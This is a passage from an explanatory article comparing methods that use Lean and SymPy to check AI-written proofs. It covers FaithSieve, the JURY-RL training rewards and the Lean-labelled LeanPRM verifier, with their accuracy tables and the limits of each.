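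### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer missed errors

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university textbook problems. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and mathematics PhD students marked the first error in each. The comparison was with a plain judge, in which the same model read the whole proof once and gave a verdict. In the table, a verdict counts as exact if it names the right step or correctly finds no error:

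| Model and problems | Plain judge, exact | FaithSieve, exact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, olympiad | 72.29% | 81.43% |
| GPT-5.4, university | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, olympiad | 53.71% | 74.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, university | 61.0% | 69.5% |

Choosing among proofs requires only judging whether each one is correct, and the errors in that judgment changed unevenly. With GPT-5.4, false rejections of correct olympiad proofs fell from 33 to 14 out of 153, while false acceptances of wrong proofs stayed at 8 out of 197. On the university problems, false rejections fell from 22 to 9 out of 130, while false acceptances rose from 4 to 6 out of 70.

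FaithSieve therefore seems most useful where correct proofs are scarce and rejecting one would be a serious loss. It offers little to a user who mainly worries about accepting a wrong proof. One likely reason is that a Lean proof can show that a suspicious-looking inference is correct, but Lean never checks inferences that nobody suspected, so it misses any errors in them.

GPT-4o is also old compared with the judge models. In earlier experiments, verifiers had more trouble with the errors of stronger models, so these rates may not hold for proofs by current systems.

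### What happens without the filter or the local steps

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured exact accuracy on the olympiad problems again:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.43% | 74.00% |
| Plain judge | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Tree of inferences, but no separate check of each | 75.71% | 65.71% |
| Model reads each local step, without Lean or SymPy | 73.43% | 71.14% |
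| Full method without the faithfulness filter | 70.86% | 70.86% |
| Full method on the original steps, without splitting them | 60.86% | 62.29% |

Formal evidence helped GPT-5.4 only when it was filtered. The model scored 73.43% when it read the local steps without formal evidence. Adding Lean and SymPy with the filter raised this to 81.43%, while adding them without the filter lowered it to 70.86%, slightly below the plain judge. A developer who adds a proof assistant without checking the translations could end up with a verifier that is slower and more expensive but no more accurate.

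A difference of more than ten points is surprising for such a lenient filter. One explanation is that the system reports the earliest step with evidence against it, so a single false refutation in step 2 would hide a real error in step 5. The experiment also loosened more than one confidence threshold, so the faithfulness score may not account for the whole difference.

Without the splitting, GPT-5.4 did more than 11 points worse than the plain judge. An original step may combine a substitution, a new fact and a change of goal, which makes it hard to translate and easy to prove in some other way. The loss may be exaggerated, because the researchers reused saved results from the full method and didn't redesign the later stages for longer steps.

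The smaller model improved on the plain judge by 20 points. About 17 of those points came from splitting the mathematics into local steps and reading them without any formal evidence, and Lean and SymPy added fewer than three.

### Whether more reading would do as well

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as the plain judge. On the university problems, the plain judge had to give only its verdict, in at most 64 tokens. Some of the improvement could therefore come simply from more reasoning.

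Two stronger baselines partly address this. On the university problems, a vote among five plain verdicts reached 76.0%, and so did a panel of two critics and an adjudicator. FaithSieve was 8.5 points ahead of both (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 14.5). But five short verdicts still use only a small fraction of FaithSieve's tokens.

Wang and colleagues matched the budgets in one experiment, using Qwen3.5-9B with its long reasoning switched off. It covered 200 examples from BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of worked solutions with marked errors:

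| Method | Exact accuracy | Tokens relative to FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | 61.0% | 100% |
| Vote among 241 plain verdicts | 51.0% | 100% |
| Panel of separate reviewers | 52.0% | 124% |
| Splitting the solution, then challenging and defending each suspected error | 55.5% | 83% |

The gain held up in the equal-budget test, although the lead over the best alternative was only 11 examples. More votes hardly helped because the model often repeated its verdict, giving the same one all 241 times on 90 of the 200 examples.

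This test is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do on real proofs, because the examples were multistep arithmetic, keeping track of objects as people swap them, and matching brackets, all of which suit a mechanical check. Nobody has yet reported how well GPT-5.4 does when it spends 125,000 tokens reading each proof carefully, so the 8.5-point lead may partly reflect the larger token budget.

### Voting proposes an answer and Lean decides

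FaithSieve uses a reader to decide where Lean should look. Majority voting can do the same job for problems with a final answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used this idea to train models on problems without known answers. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who developed CodeT.)

For each problem, the model in training writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the proposed answer. One model translates the problem and that answer into Lean, another checks that the translation is faithful, and a prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the proposed answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. This method searches for a proof of only one answer per problem, whereas FANS searches for a proof of each candidate answer.

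The proof search was useful on a problem about finding the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The right answer is 1,152, at x = 8 and y = 6. A language-model judge marked this answer wrong because it assumed that x and y must be equal "by symmetry", although the expression isn't symmetric. Lean accepted a proof that 1,152 is the right answer.

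#### When Lean is inconclusive

At the start of one training run, Lean confirmed the proposed answer for 53% of problems, rising to 71% by the end. In the remaining cases, Chen and colleagues use a fallback rule that slightly penalizes the proposed answer and divides rewards among the others:

- for the proposed answer: −cα + cα²
- for any other answer: α(z − ū) + cα²

α is the share of solutions with the proposed answer, and c is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. For each solution with another answer, z is the share of the other minority solutions that give that same answer, and ū is the average of these shares. The rewards always add up to zero.

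Suppose four of eight solutions give the proposed answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. Each of the four receives −0.0025, each of the three receives about +0.086, and the last receives about −0.248. The rule therefore hardly penalizes the proposed answer, even though it is unproved. It mainly discourages the third answer and encourages the second, without evidence that the second is right.

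The table gives each trained model's average score over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability:

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote alone | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Lean, with the fallback rule | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
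| Lean, with no reward if inconclusive | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, with a random answer rewarded if inconclusive | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Lean, with the majority rewarded if inconclusive | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

Training with Lean and the fallback rule matched training with known answers, but the last row of the table casts doubt on the smaller differences. The method in that row rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean confirms it, so, as Chen and colleagues define the rewards, it is the same as the majority-vote method. Yet the scores in the two rows differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points for two of the three models. Chance or some undescribed difference in the set-up must explain this. Training with majority rewards is prone to sudden collapse, so results from the other methods may vary less, but a gain of one or two points in a single comparison is still weak evidence.

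#### How reliable the Lean verdicts were

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean procedure were right, compared with 75.9% of those that a language-model judge accepted. However, the Lean procedure accepted only 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong answers that passed the Lean procedure to the translation and the check on its faithfulness. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, now an old model, and a current one might narrow the gap.

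Giving the prover more attempts reduced missing proofs but not mistranslations. The procedure accepted about 30% of right answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16, while the share of accepted answers that were right stayed at around 85%.

A selector could divide the work in the same way, but it might need to test more than one answer. During training, the vote missed a correct minority answer on 5% to 9% of problems. Checking the two or three most common answers did not visibly improve the trained model, but a selector could use a proof to correct the vote on such problems.

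### Using Lean to train a reader

A developer can also use Lean only in training, so that the finished verifier reads ordinary language without translating it into Lean. *LeanPRM* describes such a method. Claude models wrote proofs of about 17,800 theorems, pairing each sentence with the Lean code for the same step. They wrote each proof in one attempt, without seeing Lean's output, so the proofs still contained the models' real mistakes.

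Lean then checked the code. If a step failed, that step and all later ones received the label "incorrect". A second model call classified the failure as a mathematical error or a fault in the Lean code, which it could try to repair once. It also checked that the sentences matched the code. After further filtering, the collection had 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, none of them labelled by a human.

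The researchers used these proofs to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label every step and give an overall verdict. Its reward was

r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × V

V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, R is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels as correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels as incorrect. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier flags only the sixth, R is 1 × 1/2 and the reward is 0.65. Labelling every step as correct would make R zero, which discourages the verifier from accepting everything.

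For comparison, the researchers gave the same model equally long training on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels by people, mostly on short solutions:

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained with Lean's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, average accuracy on right and wrong proofs | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
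| IMO-GradingBench, average accuracy on right and wrong proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench, first error found | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Lean's labels gave better results than human labels on four of the five benchmarks. One of the four, LeanPRM-Bench, was made by the same procedure as the training data, so the other benchmarks are better evidence. On ProcessBench, the human labels did better by eight points. Lean rejects any unjustified step, while ProcessBench allows gaps that don't affect the solution's validity, and the researchers suspect that this difference explains the result.

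The improvement in selecting correct proofs was small. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels. The human-label verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so it could do little to narrow the choice. Large commercial models judged the same proofs far more accurately without special training, scoring 80.7 to 85.4 on the measure in the table.

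The labels contain many mistakes. Without seeing them, Claude Opus 5 examined samples of steps that had failed in Lean, and judged 13 of 30 sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error. Many correct steps had evidently failed for formal reasons and kept the wrong label. Opus 5 could be mistaken too, and it belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the proofs. The researchers didn't train a verifier on a language model's labels for the same proofs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from practising on full proofs.

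A verifier trained this way also lacks the certainty of a formal check. In one example, a proof relied on an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean had rejected the identity when the researchers made the label, but a Lean-trained verifier from a longer training run accepted the proof. All four commercial models in the comparison identified the error.

### Where formal evidence is worth its cost

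The most suitable claims for Lean are small, complete in themselves and easy to express with definitions already in its library. The quadratic example has all three qualities. FaithSieve's results by subject are broadly consistent with this:

| University subject | Proofs | Plain judge | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | 40 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Abstract algebra | 40 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
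| Real analysis | 50 | 68% | 80% |
| Topology | 20 | 65% | 80% |
| Convex analysis | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Convex optimization | 20 | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy was highest in the two kinds of algebra. Wang and colleagues suggest that objects and inferences there are clearer and fit Lean well. But the gain in abstract algebra was only two proofs, because the plain judge already made few errors there. The lack of any gain in convex optimization is also weak evidence, since with only 20 proofs the 95% confidence interval for FaithSieve's 80% accuracy runs from 58% to 92%.

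Geometry and combinatorics would probably be harder. A translator has to choose formal definitions for a diagram or a way of counting, and a failure may come from those definitions instead of from the proof. Even getting a statement to type-check is harder for some problems than for others. The translator that Chen and colleagues used succeeded on 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, but on only 66.7% of those from the 2025 AIME.

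It makes sense for a selector to have a model read all the candidates first, then use formal checks on the few inferences that would decide between the best ones. If the model already agrees with known verdicts nearly all the time, or most of the translations fail, the formal stage is unlikely to justify the extra work. A developer can test this by running the method with and without the formal evidence on a sample of marked proofs, as Wang and colleagues did.

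Research mathematics now uses both formal proof and written reasoning to check results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Manuscripts without formal proofs need a referee who reads the whole argument. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, the referee can concentrate on whether the formal theorem and its definitions match the manuscript's claim, but Lean can't establish that the result is new.
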